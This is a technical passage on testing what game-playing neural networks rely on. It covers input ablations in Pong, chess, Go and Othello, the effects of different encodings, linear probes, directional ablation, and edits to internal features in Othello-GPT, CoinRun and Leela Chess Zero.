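A second modification of Pong is a better test. Whenever the ball is moving towards the player, the program overwrites the opponent's vertical position with its previous value, so the opponent's paddle stands still until the player hits the ball. Every frame still contains two paddles and a ball in ordinary places, but the opponent's paddle no longer follows the ball while the player has to get into position.

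The table gives the scores in the normal game and with the frozen opponent. DQN, M-DQN, i-DQN and C51 are related methods that estimate the value of each move, while PPO and IMPALA adjust the policy directly. The scores for policies are averages over 30 games, excluding the best and worst quarters of the games.

| Player | Input | Normal game | Frozen opponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | Picture | 19 | −15 |
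| M-DQN | Picture | 20 | −16 |
| i-DQN | Picture | 19 | −18 |
| C51 | Picture | 5 | −13 |
| PPO | Picture | 18 | −15 |
| IMPALA | Picture | 9 | 6 |
| PPO | Separate plane for each kind of object | 19 | 17 |
| PPO | List of object positions | 19 | −20 |
| SCoBots | Objects and relations | 16 | 17 |
| People | Screen | −15.2 | −12.2 |

A score of −15 means losing 21–6. The opponent scores only when the player misses the ball, so these policies were missing it often. If the frozen paddle had only spoiled their aim, we would expect longer rallies instead of heavy defeats. Memorised sequences of moves, which Greydanus and colleagues suspected in their policy, are also an unlikely cause, because the game repeated the previous action at random a quarter of the time and a fixed sequence would not have worked even in normal play.

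The two PPO policies with object-based inputs strengthen the case that a policy can rely on the opponent's paddle. Both scored 19 in the normal game, but with the frozen opponent one scored 17 and the other −20. The policy that fell to −20 received a list of positions, so a strange-looking image cannot explain its failure. Each position in the list was also one that the object could normally take. The SCoBots kept their score, as we would expect if they were the version trained without the opponent.

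IMPALA's fall from 9 to 6 is within the uncertainty of the two scores, so there is no clear sign in this test that it relied on the opponent's movement. So not every policy trained on pictures depends on that movement, though IMPALA was already a much weaker player than DQN or PPO.

The comparison with people is meant to check that the modified game is not simply harder. Delfosse and colleagues analysed data from 128 participants, who each practised one of 15 games for 10 to 15 minutes, then played the normal version for 15 minutes and a modified version for another 15. People improved clearly on 13 of the 15 games, while even IMPALA, which coped best among the picture-based methods, lost more than half its score on 10.

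The human evidence is weaker in Pong. There were only about eight or nine players, and the 95% intervals for their average scores in the original and modified games overlap widely (−18 to −10 and −17 to −6). Everyone played the modified game second, so the improvement may come from practice. People's average score in the modified game was also not far above DQN's −15, but they had been losing badly in the original game too, whereas DQN had been winning easily. These results support the modest claim that freezing the paddle does not badly hurt the performance of someone who watches the ball, but they don't show that people play the modified game much better than the policies do.

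Together, the tests support the view that some trained policies rely on the opponent's paddle, even though a policy can win without using it. Some doubt remains because a paddle that stands still while the ball moves is unusual and may simply confuse the policy. Tracking the policy's own paddle, whose position can't be read from the scores, would help to separate these explanations. A policy that uses the opponent's paddle as a stand-in for the ball should move towards the height at which the opponent froze, while a confused policy's misses should be unrelated to that height.

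A more decisive control would change only the picture, not the game. The researcher could draw the opponent's paddle a few pixels above its true position, then repeat the test with larger and smaller shifts. A policy that copies the opponent's paddle would place its own paddle too high by some or all of the shift, and the size of the error would indicate how heavily it weighs the opponent's paddle against the ball. In a second version, the researcher would recolour the opponent's paddle but draw it in its true position, which makes the picture unfamiliar without removing any information about the ball. A policy that follows the shifted paddle but plays normally with the recoloured one relies on the paddle's position. If the policy collapses in both versions, its collapse with the invisible opponent may have come from the unfamiliar picture alone.

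## How the encoding of the game changes the result

Delfosse and colleagues froze the opponent in Pong and tested two of their PPO policies, which received much the same facts in different forms. The policy given a separate plane for each kind of object scored 17, and the one given a list of object positions scored −20. An ablation tests a fact as one encoding presents it, so the result may not hold for another encoding of the same game.

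In the coin game, for example, the original encoding gives the arrow and the lamp one number each. A designer could keep the arrow's number but replace the lamp's with one that is +1 if the lamp agrees with the arrow and −1 if it doesn't. Both encodings contain the same information, because multiplying the two new numbers gives back the lamp's value. If the arrow's number is removed from the original encoding, a newly trained policy can still follow the lamp and win 100% of its games. If it is removed from the new encoding, the remaining number is always +1, so no policy can win more than 50%.

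### Inputs the network could calculate for itself

Many encodings include inputs that can be computed from other inputs. In Go, the stones on the board determine every stone's liberties. For example, a white stone in the middle of the board might have black stones on three sides and an empty point on the fourth. The white plane has a 1 at the white stone, and the black plane has a 1 at each of the three black stones. Another plane marks stones with exactly one liberty, so it also has a 1 at the white stone. If a designer leaves out the liberty planes and trains the network again, the white stone's one liberty can still be computed from the stone planes.

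Removing the liberty planes removes no information, because the network can still calculate liberties from the positions of the stones. Connected stones share their liberties, so for a long chain the network needs several layers to follow the chain across the board and count the empty points beside it. The effect of removing the planes depends on how well the network can do this. In Clark and Storkey's test, accuracy fell by about one percentage point. KataGo needed about 50% more training without liberties and its other Go-specific inputs.

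Zeroing the liberty planes of a trained policy gives it contradictory input. The stone planes still show a white stone with one liberty, but the liberty planes no longer give a liberty count for any stone.

In *WallZero*, Chen, Arjonilla and colleagues (2026) measured a much larger effect in WallGo, a 7×7 board game from a Netflix series. On each turn, a player moves a stone up to two steps and then builds a wall next to it. The player who encloses more territory wins. They trained four versions of an AlphaZero-style program for the same amount of time and had them play each other, both from an empty board and from a set opening with four stones.

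| Input | Planes | Average win rate, empty board | Average win rate, four stones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stones, walls and turn | 8 | 10.65% | 10.45% |
| Territory added | 11 | 27.05% | 28.65% |
| Reachable squares added | 13 | 79.43% | 78.88% |
| Four steps of history added | 49 | 82.87% | 82.02% |

The two reachable-square planes mark where each player's stones could go in one turn. The stones and walls already determine this, yet adding the planes raised the average win rate by more than 50 points. These networks had only one residual block, a short group of layers, so they had little capacity to trace paths around walls. A deeper network might gain much less from the planes. The team later trained a network with ten blocks, but only with all 49 planes, so this run did not test that. The last row of the table is weak evidence about history, because that version also trained on rotated and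 reflected copies of its positions.

### The board from the mover's side

In a chess position with only a white rook on a1, a black rook on a8, the white king on g1 and the black king on g8, whoever is to move should capture the other rook. If the encoding has fixed white and black planes, the piece planes are the same whoever is to move, and only the colour plane, with 1 for White to move and 0 for Black, shows whose turn it is. If a researcher sets that plane to 0 when White is to move, the policy receives the same input as on Black's turn. It should then prefer the capture on a1, which White can't play.

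Many chess programs instead encode the board from the perspective of the player to move. Their planes hold "own" and "opposing" pieces, and the program mirrors the board when Black is to move. Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program modelled on AlphaZero, does this, according to a reply to Balaz (2020), in *Input planes for neural network*. In this encoding, the two rook positions have identical piece planes and the same best move, "own rook takes the rook at the far end". Setting the colour plane to 0 should therefore change nothing for a policy that plays this position well.

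That null result would not show that the policy ignores whose turn it is, because the turn now determines how all the other planes are arranged. The colour plane adds only whether the mover is called White or Black. Once the board is mirrored, that label doesn't matter to play, since the rules are the same for both sides.

A network can still rely on the colour label, because White wins more often than Black, which makes the label useful for predicting results, and because people may choose different openings with each colour. In *Representation Matters for Mastering Chess*, Czech, Blüml and colleagues (2023) removed the colour plane from their encoding because it could bias the evaluation towards White regardless of the position.

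### Leela Chess Zero's 112 planes

*The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025), a study of how Leela's network arrives at its moves, lists the network's inputs. The last column of the table follows from the rules of chess. A half-move is one player's turn.

| Input | Planes | Where else the network could find it |
|---|---|---|
| Current pieces, by type and player | 12 | Mostly in the previous position |
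| Whether the current position is a repetition | 1 | In the past positions, if it last occurred four or six half-moves ago |
| Pieces in the seven previous positions | 84 | Each position nearly repeats the next |
| Whether each of those was a repetition | 7 | Partly in the older positions |
| Castling rights | 4 | In the piece planes, if the king or rook has left its starting square |
| Side to move | 1 | Nowhere for certain, but it hardly matters on a mirrored board |
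| Half-moves since the last capture or pawn move | 1 | In the past positions, if there was one in the last seven half-moves |
| All zeros and all ones | 2 | They hold no information about the game |

Some of these overlaps are exact. Suppose White is to move and a researcher zeroes the current plane for White's knights. Black made the last move, so White's knights stand where they stood one half-move earlier, unless Black has just captured one, in which case a black piece now stands on its square. The previous knight plane and the current black planes therefore determine the missing plane.

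Other overlaps hold only in some positions. A white king on g1 shows that White can no longer castle, but if the king moved and returned to e1 twenty half-moves ago, only the castling planes show that White has lost the right. A test on randomly chosen positions includes both cases, but may include few of the second.

Sandmann and colleagues describe the two constant planes as leftovers from Leela's earlier convolutional networks, which processed the board in small windows. In such a network, a plane of ones can show where the board ends, as the edge plane did in Clark and Storkey's Go networks. The network they studied is a transformer, which treats each square as a separate item and receives a fixed list of the squares a piece could reach from that square, so the plane of ones no longer has a purpose. Whether a plane is useful therefore depends on the network as well as on the other planes.

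The table applies to Leela's classic input. AlphaZero used 119 planes, and Leela has supported a more flexible format since version 0.32, according to Leela Chess Zero's *Alphazero Primer*.

### What the past positions carry

The classic input has no plane for *en passant*, the rule that a pawn that has just advanced two squares can be captured as if it had advanced only one. Suppose White has a pawn on e5 and Black has just played a pawn from d7 to d5. The previous position has the pawn on d7 and the current one has it on d5, so the network can infer that White may capture it. If a researcher replaces every past position with a copy of the current one, the pawn appears to have been on d5 all along, and the input no longer contains enough information to determine whether the capture is legal.

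The encoding used by Czech and colleagues has a separate plane for the en passant square and records history in 16 planes, as the start and end squares of the last eight moves. Removing these 16 planes leaves the en passant plane intact. Removing the history therefore deletes only a second copy of the en passant information in this encoding, but deletes the only copy in Leela's.

Text formats for chess differ in a similar way. Czech and colleagues mention earlier language models that learned from games in PGN, which lists the moves from the start but doesn't show the board. Deleting the past moves from a PGN game therefore also deletes the position. FEN, another standard format, describes a single position in one line, including castling rights and the en passant square, but leaves out earlier positions. If a language model plays worse with FEN than with PGN, the cause may be the missing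 history, or the model may have seen less FEN in training.

A policy may also use history when the rules don't require it. In the forum thread *Trying to understand AlphaZero and LC0*, Cosmo Bobak quotes KataGo's author, David Wu, as calling recent history "genuinely informative and valuable" in AlphaZero-style training. One plausible reason is that a search chose the opponent's last move, so the move gives some information about what the search found.

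Cooke (2018), in *How Leela uses history planes*, gives a small example from an early Leela network. When Cooke's program sent Leela only the current position, Leela advanced a pawn to d5 and missed the reply Bb4, which wins White's queen by pinning it to the king. With the full game as input, the same network accounted for the reply and castled instead. Leela searched before choosing each move, but searching about 2,000 positions in the first case did not correct the network's mistake.

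Cooke then compared the probability that the network gave to Bb4 after different preparatory moves by Black.

| Black's previous move | Defends b4 | Bb4 with history | Bb4 without history |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knight to c6 | Yes | 19.3% | 0.31% |
| Pawn to a5 | Yes | 18.4% | 0.74% |
| Knight to g6 | No | 0.06% | 0.12% |

The current board shows that b4 is defended, whether or not the input includes history. The past positions also show that Black has *just* defended it, and Cooke suggests that the network uses this to identify moves that have recently become possible. The third row supports this idea, since history made no such difference when the last move was unrelated to b4. Three related positions can't show how common the effect is.

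A participant in the thread objected that Leela had always trained with history, so a fair test would require training a network without it from the start. That test would measure how much training with the history planes helps, while Cooke's comparison measures how much this network relies on them.

### How Leela handles missing history

The effect of removing history also depends on what the program puts in its place. According to Leela Chess Zero's *Engine parameters*, the program can fill in missing past positions always, never, or only when the game begins from a non-standard position, which is the default. The entry gives no figure for the effect on playing strength. In Balaz's thread, the developer of another program says his program ignores history and uses copies of the current board instead. But in chess, the board can't stay unchanged for seven half-moves. Empty past boards would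 be natural at the start of a game but not in a middlegame.

Sandmann and colleagues avoided the problem by downloading the game behind each of their test puzzles and replaying it up to the puzzle. They also mention a version of the network that other researchers fine-tuned for interpretability work. It generally behaves like the original, with minor differences in individual positions. This suggests that further training can make up for much of the missing history, but it is little evidence of how much the original network relies on that history.

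Leela's search complicates the test further because the program stores the network's evaluations for reuse and, by default, ignores history when it looks one up. The search may therefore use an evaluation that the network made for the same position with a different past. Since the intact program already uses some wrong histories, comparing it with a program that receives no history may understate the effect of removing history. The size of this error depends on how often the same board recurs with a different past. *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (Braun, 2026) reports that most apparent repeats within the search disappeared once castling rights, en passant, the half-move count and the history relevant to repetition also had to match.

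A researcher can turn off this reuse by including the full history in the lookup. The search still detects draws by repetition from the rules, even if the network receives no history. A null result from whole games could therefore mean that the search supplied the information the network lacked.

### Past positions in Chomp

*AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games* (Kong, Ram and Yu, 2026) tested the effect of including past positions in the network's input for the game of Chomp. In Chomp, two players take turns choosing a square on a rectangular grid, which removes that square and everything below and to the right of it. The player who takes the upper-left corner loses. The best moves depend only on the remaining squares, so a player doesn't need to know past positions. But earlier work by Riis on Nim, a related game, had suggested that a network might find the winning pattern more easily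 if its input included several consecutive positions.

Kong and colleagues trained one AlphaZero program on the current board and another on a short stack of recent boards, and kept the rest of the training the same. They then used an exact solver to check how often each program chose a winning move when one existed. The results combine three training runs per program.

| Test | Board | Current board only | Several recent boards |
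|---|---|---|---|
| 60 full games | 9×10 | 60.9% | 48.3% |
| 60 full games | 10×11 | 47.4% | 46.3% |
| Random positions | 9×10 | 17 of 34 | 6 of 34 |
| Random positions | 10×11 | 14 of 35 | 10 of 35 |

History didn't help in any of the tests, and on the 9×10 board the programs with history did clearly worse. Irrelevant inputs may have slowed the learning, as they did in Senapati and Hanna's movement tasks. The random positions came from random play, so the stack of recent boards may also have differed from those the network was trained on. Kong and colleagues tested only the final networks, so it is unknown whether the programs with history would have caught up with more training.

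Giving the network better feedback had a far larger effect. A third program, which received only the current board but also learned from the solver's winning moves, chose correctly in 94.8% of cases on the 9×10 board and in all cases on the 10×11 board in full games. The current board evidently contained enough information. This result doesn't show whether history matters in chess, where earlier moves affect which moves are legal.

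### One fact in many planes

An ablation removes planes or numbers from the input, but the researcher usually wants to know whether a fact about the game matters, and facts rarely correspond one to one with planes or numbers. For example, each of Penumbra's 104 retrainings removed a single plane, while AlphaDefect's identity test removed every identity number and the associated facts.

The two chess encodings in the study by Czech and colleagues show how much the unit matters. The older one has 39 planes. The newer one drops the colour and the move number and adds 15 planes, all of which the network could calculate from the pieces:

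- one plane for all of the mover's pieces and one for all of the opponent's
- five for the mover's number of pawns, knights, bishops, rooks and queens, and five for the difference from the opponent's numbers
- one each for a chequerboard pattern, the pieces giving check, and whether the players' only bishops stand on opposite colours.

Suppose the mover has a queen on d1, and a researcher zeroes the plane for the mover's queens. In the older encoding, the position now looks as if the mover has lost the queen, unless one of the last eight moves reveals it. In the newer encoding, the plane for all of the mover's pieces still has a 1 at d1, although no piece plane shows a piece there, and the count still shows one queen. The network therefore has enough information to infer that the queen is on d1. It is uncertain whether a trained network would do so, because it never had to during training.

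The opposite problem arises when several facts share one plane. *Binary masks*, an encoding for Atari games, draw every object as a white box in the same plane. Zeroing that plane in Pong removes both paddles and the ball. To test the opponent's paddle alone, the researcher has to erase its box. If each kind of object has its own plane, the researcher can zero the opponent's plane instead.

### What fifteen extra planes did in chess

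Czech and colleagues trained networks to predict moves and results from more than a million games between players rated above 2200, with three training runs per setting. Their main reported gain, up to 180 Elo, came from using the new inputs together with a new value output. The new output predicts the chances of a win, a draw and a loss and the number of half-moves left, while the old one gave a single score. The researchers also tested each change separately.

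| Change | Moves predicted correctly | Value error | Elo gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| New inputs | 58.63% → 58.67% | 0.4448 → 0.4371 | 96.7 ± 30.4 |
| New value output | 58.50% → 58.73% | 0.4406 → 0.4356 | 33.2 ± 19.0 |

The separate gains add up to about 130 points. This total needn't match the 180-point figure, which comes from a tournament with a different network.

The new inputs raised accuracy by 0.04 points, well within the variation between training runs. The value error fell by much more than it varied between runs. Because the search relies on the value estimates during play, this drop probably accounts for most of the 97 points. Measuring only accuracy would have made the 15 extra planes look useless. The test can't show which planes helped, or whether dropping the colour and the move number contributed.

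Czech and colleagues used Integrated Gradients to find out which inputs the finished network used. This method moves the input step by step from a baseline to its actual value and adds up how the output responds along the way. Among the new inputs, the planes for all of a player's pieces had the most influence, although each is the sum of six planes the network already had. In the older encoding, the colour plane and the history had little influence. But the scores are averages of positive and negative values, so if the colour plane raises the estimate for White and lowers it for Black, the two effects can cancel out.

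They also checked how well the new version evaluated endgames in which each player has one bishop and the two stand on opposite colours. Such endgames are often drawn even when one side has extra pawns. In 15 drawn examples, the estimate's average distance from zero fell from 0.447 to 0.399. But the new version's estimate was closer to zero in only 8 of the 15, and its new value output could also explain the improvement. This is little evidence that the special plane for opposite-coloured bishops helped.

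### Six encodings of the same Atari games

*Deep Reinforcement Learning via Object-Centric Attention* (Blüml, Derstroff and colleagues, 2025) offers a better comparison of encodings. The researchers trained PPO policies on six encodings of the same Atari games. In Pong, the policies reached the maximum score of 21 with all six encodings. They were then tested against the frozen and the invisible opponent, without further training.

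| Input | Normal game | Frozen opponent | Invisible opponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grey picture | 21 | −4.4 | Not reported |
| Picture with the background removed | 21 | 20 | 21 |
| Every object as a white box | 21 | 11.3 | 21 |
| Boxes shaded by kind of object | 21 | 8.3 | 21 |
| Separate plane for each kind of object | 21 | 12.4 | 21 |
| List of object properties | 21 | −21 | −20.9 |

Judging by the test with the invisible opponent, the opponent's paddle is vital to the policy that receives a list and irrelevant to the four that receive masks or planes. Yet three of those four lost many points when the paddle froze. They probably use the paddle when it is present and rely on the ball when it isn't. Policy S in the coin game behaves similarly, since it does worse when the arrow is redrawn but not when it is zeroed.

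Blüml and colleagues suggest that masks draw the network's attention to the ball, which bounces off the player's own paddle, because convolutional networks respond most readily to things that are close together. This may explain why the list did so badly, since a list doesn't keep nearby objects together. This explanation is less convincing for the grey picture, which also went to a convolutional network. Pong's background is almost blank, so removing it should have made little difference.

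Some of the gap may come from variation between training runs. The interval for separate planes with a frozen opponent runs from −1 to 20, and the one for white boxes from −2 to 20. The picture-based PPO policies of Delfosse and colleagues scored −15 in the same test, compared with −4.4 here. The difference between the list and the masks is too large and consistent to come from this variation, especially with the invisible opponent.

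The masks also acted as retraining ablations in other games, because they removed parts of the picture that seem essential. In Ms. Pac-Man they hid the maze, but the policies scored between 4,549 and 7,188, compared with 3,174 for the full picture. In Skiing, plain boxes hid which way the skier was facing, but the scores hardly changed. The network received the last four frames, so its input still showed the skier's direction through the change in position.

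In River Raid, the player flies a plane along a river. The masks hid the banks, but the masked policies scored about 8,000, slightly more than the picture-based policy's 7,849. On a straightened river, the picture-based policy still scored 6,689, while the masked ones fell below 3,000. The masked policies may have learned the river's usual course from the objects along it, so that they didn't need to see the banks as long as the course stayed the same.

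### Testing every route to a fact

A researcher who wants to know about a fact, and not just about one plane, can adapt the usual procedure as follows.

1. Describe the fact in terms of the game, such as "White may capture this pawn en passant", before looking at the encoding.
2. List every input from which the network could work it out, including derived inputs, past positions and the orientation of the board. As a check, train a small separate model to predict the fact from the inputs that would remain. If it succeeds, the list is incomplete.
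3. List the routes outside the policy network, such as the value network, the search, stored evaluations and the filter that removes illegal moves.
4. Change all these routes together, so that the altered inputs agree with each other.
5. Repeat the test in a second encoding that contains the same information in another form, with the same training data, a network of similar size and several training runs for each.

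The pawn on d5 gives a convenient test of en passant in Leela. The researcher keeps the current position but changes the history so that Black's pawn came from d6 instead of d7. White can no longer capture it en passant, but every board in the history is still possible. The count of half-moves since the last pawn move is zero in both versions, so it needs no change.

Leela removes illegal moves before it turns the network's scores into probabilities, so the score for an illegal en passant capture never affects play, and the network may never have learned to lower it. A researcher who looks only at that score could find that the ablation has no effect and wrongly conclude that the network can't recognise en passant. The value estimate is a better measure in positions where being able to capture en passant changes who is winning.

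In the encoding of Czech and colleagues, the same test requires clearing the en passant plane and changing the last move from d7–d5 to d6–d5. Clearing only the plane would leave the two-square advance visible among the last moves. If the value estimate changes after the full edit in both encodings, the result is unlikely to be caused by how one encoding arranges its planes. If it changes in only one, the researcher should first check that both networks play equally well, because existing networks with different encodings usually differ in their training too.

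## Features the network computes for itself

The en passant test is possible because a researcher can write a different history into Leela's input. Many other facts about a position, such as whether a piece is pinned, have no input of their own. A piece is *pinned* if moving it would expose the king behind it to capture. For example, a white knight on e4 is pinned if the white king is on e1, a black rook is on e8 and there is nothing else between them. No plane in Leela's encoding marks pinned pieces, so the network has to compute pins from the piece planes.

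Zeroing the plane for Black's rooks would remove the pin, but it would also remove all of Black's rooks from the input. Moving the rook to d8 would also end the pin, but the rook would then attack different squares. To remove only the pin, a researcher has to find where the network computes it and disable that computation.

### From a probe to an ablation

Each layer of a network passes a list of numbers, called *activations*, to the next. A *probe* is a small classifier that predicts a fact from these activations. To build one for pins, a researcher runs the network on many positions, records the activations h after some layer, and has an ordinary chess program label each position according to whether the knight is pinned. The simplest kind is a linear probe,

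p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b)),

where w·h is a weighted sum of the activations and p is the estimated probability of a pin. Training adjusts the weights w and the constant b but leaves the game network as it is. The researcher then tests the probe on positions from other games.

If the probe works, w gives a direction along which the activations differ between positions with and without the pin. Let u be w scaled to length 1. The ablation replaces h with

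h′ = h − (h·u)u

and runs the remaining layers on h′. Now w·h′ is always 0, so the probe gives the same answer for every position. The researcher can measure the effect on moves, estimates and results as in an input ablation. As with inputs, the replacement value matters, because h·u may never be 0 in real positions.

Damaging any part of a network can make it play worse, so the researcher should also disable random components of equal size for comparison. If the ablation removes a single direction, the control should change h by the same distance. In a layer with 512 activations, a random direction accounts for only 1/512 of the squared length of h on average, or about 0.2%. The probe's direction may account for much more, in which case removing it would do more damage even if it had nothing to do with pins. The researcher should also check positions without pins, where the ablation should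 have little effect.

### Why a successful probe is not enough

A probe can predict a fact that the network never uses. In the coin game, Policy A uses only the arrow, but a probe on its activations could predict the lamp perfectly because the arrow and lamp always agree. Activations also retain a lot of the input, whether or not any later layer uses it.

Pálsson and Björnsson (2024), in *Empirical Evaluation of Concept Probing for Game-Playing Agents*, compared probe accuracy with playing strength. They studied the small neural network that recent versions of the chess engine Stockfish use to evaluate positions. For each of six concepts, they trained a new network only on positions where the concept did not apply. Each new network then played 9,000 games against one trained on all the positions.

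| Positions left out of training | Elo lost |
|---|---|
| Only one player has a queen | 31.6 ± 3.8 |
| Only one player has two bishops | 21.7 ± 3.6 |
| Only one player has two rooks | 11.7 ± 3.4 |
| Only one player has two knights | 10.0 ± 3.8 |
| Each player has one bishop, on opposite colours | 6.7 ± 3.3 |
| Five pawns stand on dark squares | 1.8 ± 3.3 |

In the normal network, probes detected the pair of bishops and the pair of knights with almost the same accuracy, but leaving out the bishop positions lowered Elo by twice as much. Across all six concepts, the correlation between Elo loss and probe accuracy was 0.69 for linear probes and 0.73 for probes that were small neural networks. Elo loss correlated more strongly with the fall in accuracy from the normal network to the retrained one, at 0.83 and 0.92 respectively. Six concepts are too few to estimate these correlations precisely.

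For the less important concepts, probes did about as well on the networks that had never trained on positions containing them. Those networks were never trained on a one-sided pair of knights, so its usefulness can't have led them to represent it. The probes must have read the concept from activations that served other purposes.

The Elo losses measure how much training on certain positions helps, which is closer to training value than to reliance. They show that probe accuracy is a poor measure of importance, but they don't show which concepts the finished network uses. Finding that out requires intervening on the network itself, and even then the probe may give the wrong direction. Pálsson and Björnsson cite work by Kumar and colleagues in which removing a concept using a probe left part of it in place and sometimes destroyed other useful features that the probe had used to make its predictions.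 After an ablation, it is therefore worth training a new probe on h′ to check that the fact is gone.

### "Mine" and "yours" in Othello

An unsuccessful probe can be just as misleading. The best-known example comes from Othello, a game on an 8×8 board in which players turn a line of opposing discs to their own colour by trapping it between two of their own. In *Emergent World Representations*, Kenneth Li (not the Li of the masked Pong experiment), Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a network called Othello-GPT on 20 million games of random legal moves. Its only input is the list of squares played so far, and its task is to predict a legal next move, whether or not it is a good one. Its top choice was illegal only 0.01% of the time. The error rate was still only 0.02% when they left a quarter of all possible games out of its training, so it had not simply memorised games.

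A person would have to work out the current board to find the legal moves. Li and colleagues trained probes to predict whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes were wrong on at least 20.4% of squares, not much better than the 26.7% error on an untrained network. Non-linear probes reduced the error to 1.7%. Li and colleagues concluded that the network represents the board, but not in a simple linear form.

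Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, then used linear probes on the same network to predict whether a disc was "mine" (the player to move) or "yours" (the opponent), instead of "black" or "white". Accuracy reached 99.6%, compared with 75.0% for black and white. The network represented the board from the mover's side, as many chess encodings do.

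A little algebra shows why the original labels failed. Let m be +1 for the mover's disc and −1 for the opponent's, and let t be +1 if Black is to move and −1 if White is. A disc is black when m and t are equal. Suppose the network stores m and t along separate directions. A linear probe can then compute only a sum such as

am + ct + k,

and answer "black" if it is positive. For black discs, m and t are both +1 or both −1, so a + c + k and −a − c + k must both be positive. Adding them gives k > 0. For white discs, a − c + k and −a + c + k must both be negative, which gives k < 0. No choice of weights satisfies both conditions, although the activations contain everything needed to name the colour. A non-linear probe can combine m and t in other ways, so it succeeds.

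A failed search therefore shows only that one kind of probe did not find one description of the feature in the layers searched. The network may store the information in another form. Pálsson and Björnsson saw a related failure in a network that compressed chess positions into 32 numbers and then reconstructed the positions from those numbers alone. During training, a linear probe on the 32 numbers became worse at detecting whether White had a queen, even though the reconstruction kept that information.

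### Changing the board inside the network

Nanda and colleagues tested whether Othello-GPT uses its internal representation of the board by editing that representation. They changed an opponent's disc to the mover's by adding the probe's "mine" direction for that square to the activations at every layer. They then took the network's N most probable moves, where N is the number of legal moves on the altered board, and counted the illegal moves included and the legal moves left out.

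Over 1,000 test cases, the edit reduced the average number of errors, judged against the altered board, from 2.72 to 0.10. Erasing a disc by adding the "empty" direction reduced it from 2.73 to 0.02. These results are stronger evidence than a drop in accuracy after zeroing, because random damage is very unlikely to produce exactly the moves that are legal on a different board.

The network may also have other ways to find legal moves. From about move 30, it often had all the legal moves right at an earlier layer than the one where the probes could read the whole board correctly. Nanda and colleagues suggest that late in the game, with few empty squares left, the network may use simpler rules that don't need every disc. Edits to the board still worked in 1,000 late positions, with an average of 0.112 errors, so the network was still using the board.

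Smaller Othello networks clearly show that a feature can be present but not used. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports that a one-layer network chose legal moves about 95% of the time. Linear probes could read the board from its activations about as well as from the first layer of larger networks, but editing the board along the probes' directions did not change its moves accordingly. The same edits worked in a four-layer network. One likely reason is that a one-layer network has no later layers that could work out moves from the board.

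In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven kinds of language model on Othello games and recovered the board from them with up to 99% accuracy, using a method that needs no labelled examples. The models also learned similar board features. Internal boards appear to be common in networks trained this way, but as the one-layer network shows, we can't say that a network uses its board until we have tested that network with an intervention.

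### Blinding a network to obstacles in CoinRun

A 2020 experiment disabled features in a network that plays CoinRun, rather than replacing one fact with another as the Othello edits did. CoinRun is a platform game in which the player dodges saws and moving enemies to reach a coin. The game generates a new level each time, so the network can't memorise a route.

The researchers looked for patterns of activation that contributed to the network's estimate of its chance of success, and found one for saws and another for enemies moving left. They then edited the next layer's weights so that the layer first subtracts the pattern's direction, which is the same as replacing h with h′. Each version of the network played 10,000 levels. The table gives the percentage of levels each version failed, by cause.

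| Network | Saw | Enemy moving left | Enemy moving right | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.37% | 0.16% | 0.12% | 0.08% |
| Blinded to saws | 12.76% | 0.16% | 0.08% | 0.05% |
| Blinded to enemies moving left | 0.36% | 4.69% | 0.97% | 0.07% |

Blinding the network to saws made it run into saws about 34 times as often, while its other failures stayed the same or fell slightly. General damage would have raised every type of failure. The other edit also raised collisions with enemies moving right, but enemies can turn round, so some of these may be enemies that the network failed to see before they turned.

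The internal edit only partly removed the network's ability to detect saws. When the researchers made the saws invisible in the game itself, the original network failed 32.20% of levels because of them. The edit increased these failures by only about 39% as much as invisible saws did. Further edits could not raise that share much above half without harming other abilities. The network evidently had other ways to detect saws, so the drop in performance after disabling one pattern understates how much the network relies on detecting them.

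### Look-ahead in Leela Chess Zero

In Leela, researchers have studied information about future moves. Leela's transformer keeps a separate list of activations for each square. An *attention head* is a component that copies information between squares, with a separate strength for each of the 64 × 64 = 4,096 ordered pairs of squares. In 2024, Jenner and colleagues studied puzzles that have a single winning line and found that one head, L12H12 (head 12 in layer 12), often carries information from the square of the player's follow-up move back to the square of the move the network is choosing.

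In *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, Cruz (2025) sorted such puzzles by the squares the moves go to and whether the line ends in checkmate. He replaced a head's activations with those from a slightly altered board on which the winning move no longer worked, and measured the fall in the log-odds of that move, ln[p/(1 − p)]. L12H12 had the largest effect, a fall of 0.73, in three-move puzzles where the opponent captures the piece that has just moved and the player then moves to a different square. This would reduce a probability of 50% to about 33%. When all three moves went to different squares, no single head had a strong effect.

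L12H12 mattered more in puzzles that end in checkmate. Another head, L12H17, mattered more in those that don't, and mainly in longer lines. These are differences of degree, but large enough to affect a conclusion. If Cruz had tested L12H17 only on three-move puzzles, the head would have seemed unimportant.

Sandmann and colleagues narrowed the ablation of L12H12 to a single attention entry, the one that links the follow-up move's square to the first move's square. They studied 8,648 "forgotten" puzzles, in which the right move is the network's top choice at some middle layer but not in the final output. In each puzzle, they set that entry to zero and then, for comparison, set the head's other 4,095 entries to zero instead. The single entry had the larger effect in 61.6% of the puzzles. In one of them, zeroing that entry reduced the right move's probability from 5.8% to 1.0%.

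A count of solved puzzles would have missed this effect, because the network already gets every forgotten puzzle wrong and no ablation can lower its score on them. The log-odds show that the look-ahead still raises the probability of the right move, even though something else outweighs it.

Sandmann and colleagues suspected that the network had learned to prefer safe moves, because its later layers increasingly favoured them. They tested this by pushing the activations near the end of the network in a direction that gives less weight to the opponent's threats. The network then solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles, and its success rate on a general set of 10,000 puzzles rose from 88.6% to 92.4%. Pushing in 50 random directions, with the strength chosen in the same way, helped far less. This control was needed because any disturbance of the network's final answer might have helped when that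 answer was wrong.

### A pawn that hides a checkmate

Probes find only the concepts that researchers think to look for. In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained substitute layers that imitate the layers of a Leela network but have only a few active features at a time. They then worked out what each feature responds to, so they did not have to start from a list of concepts. In their tests, one feature in the first layer was active on every square that held one of the player's own pawns and on no others.

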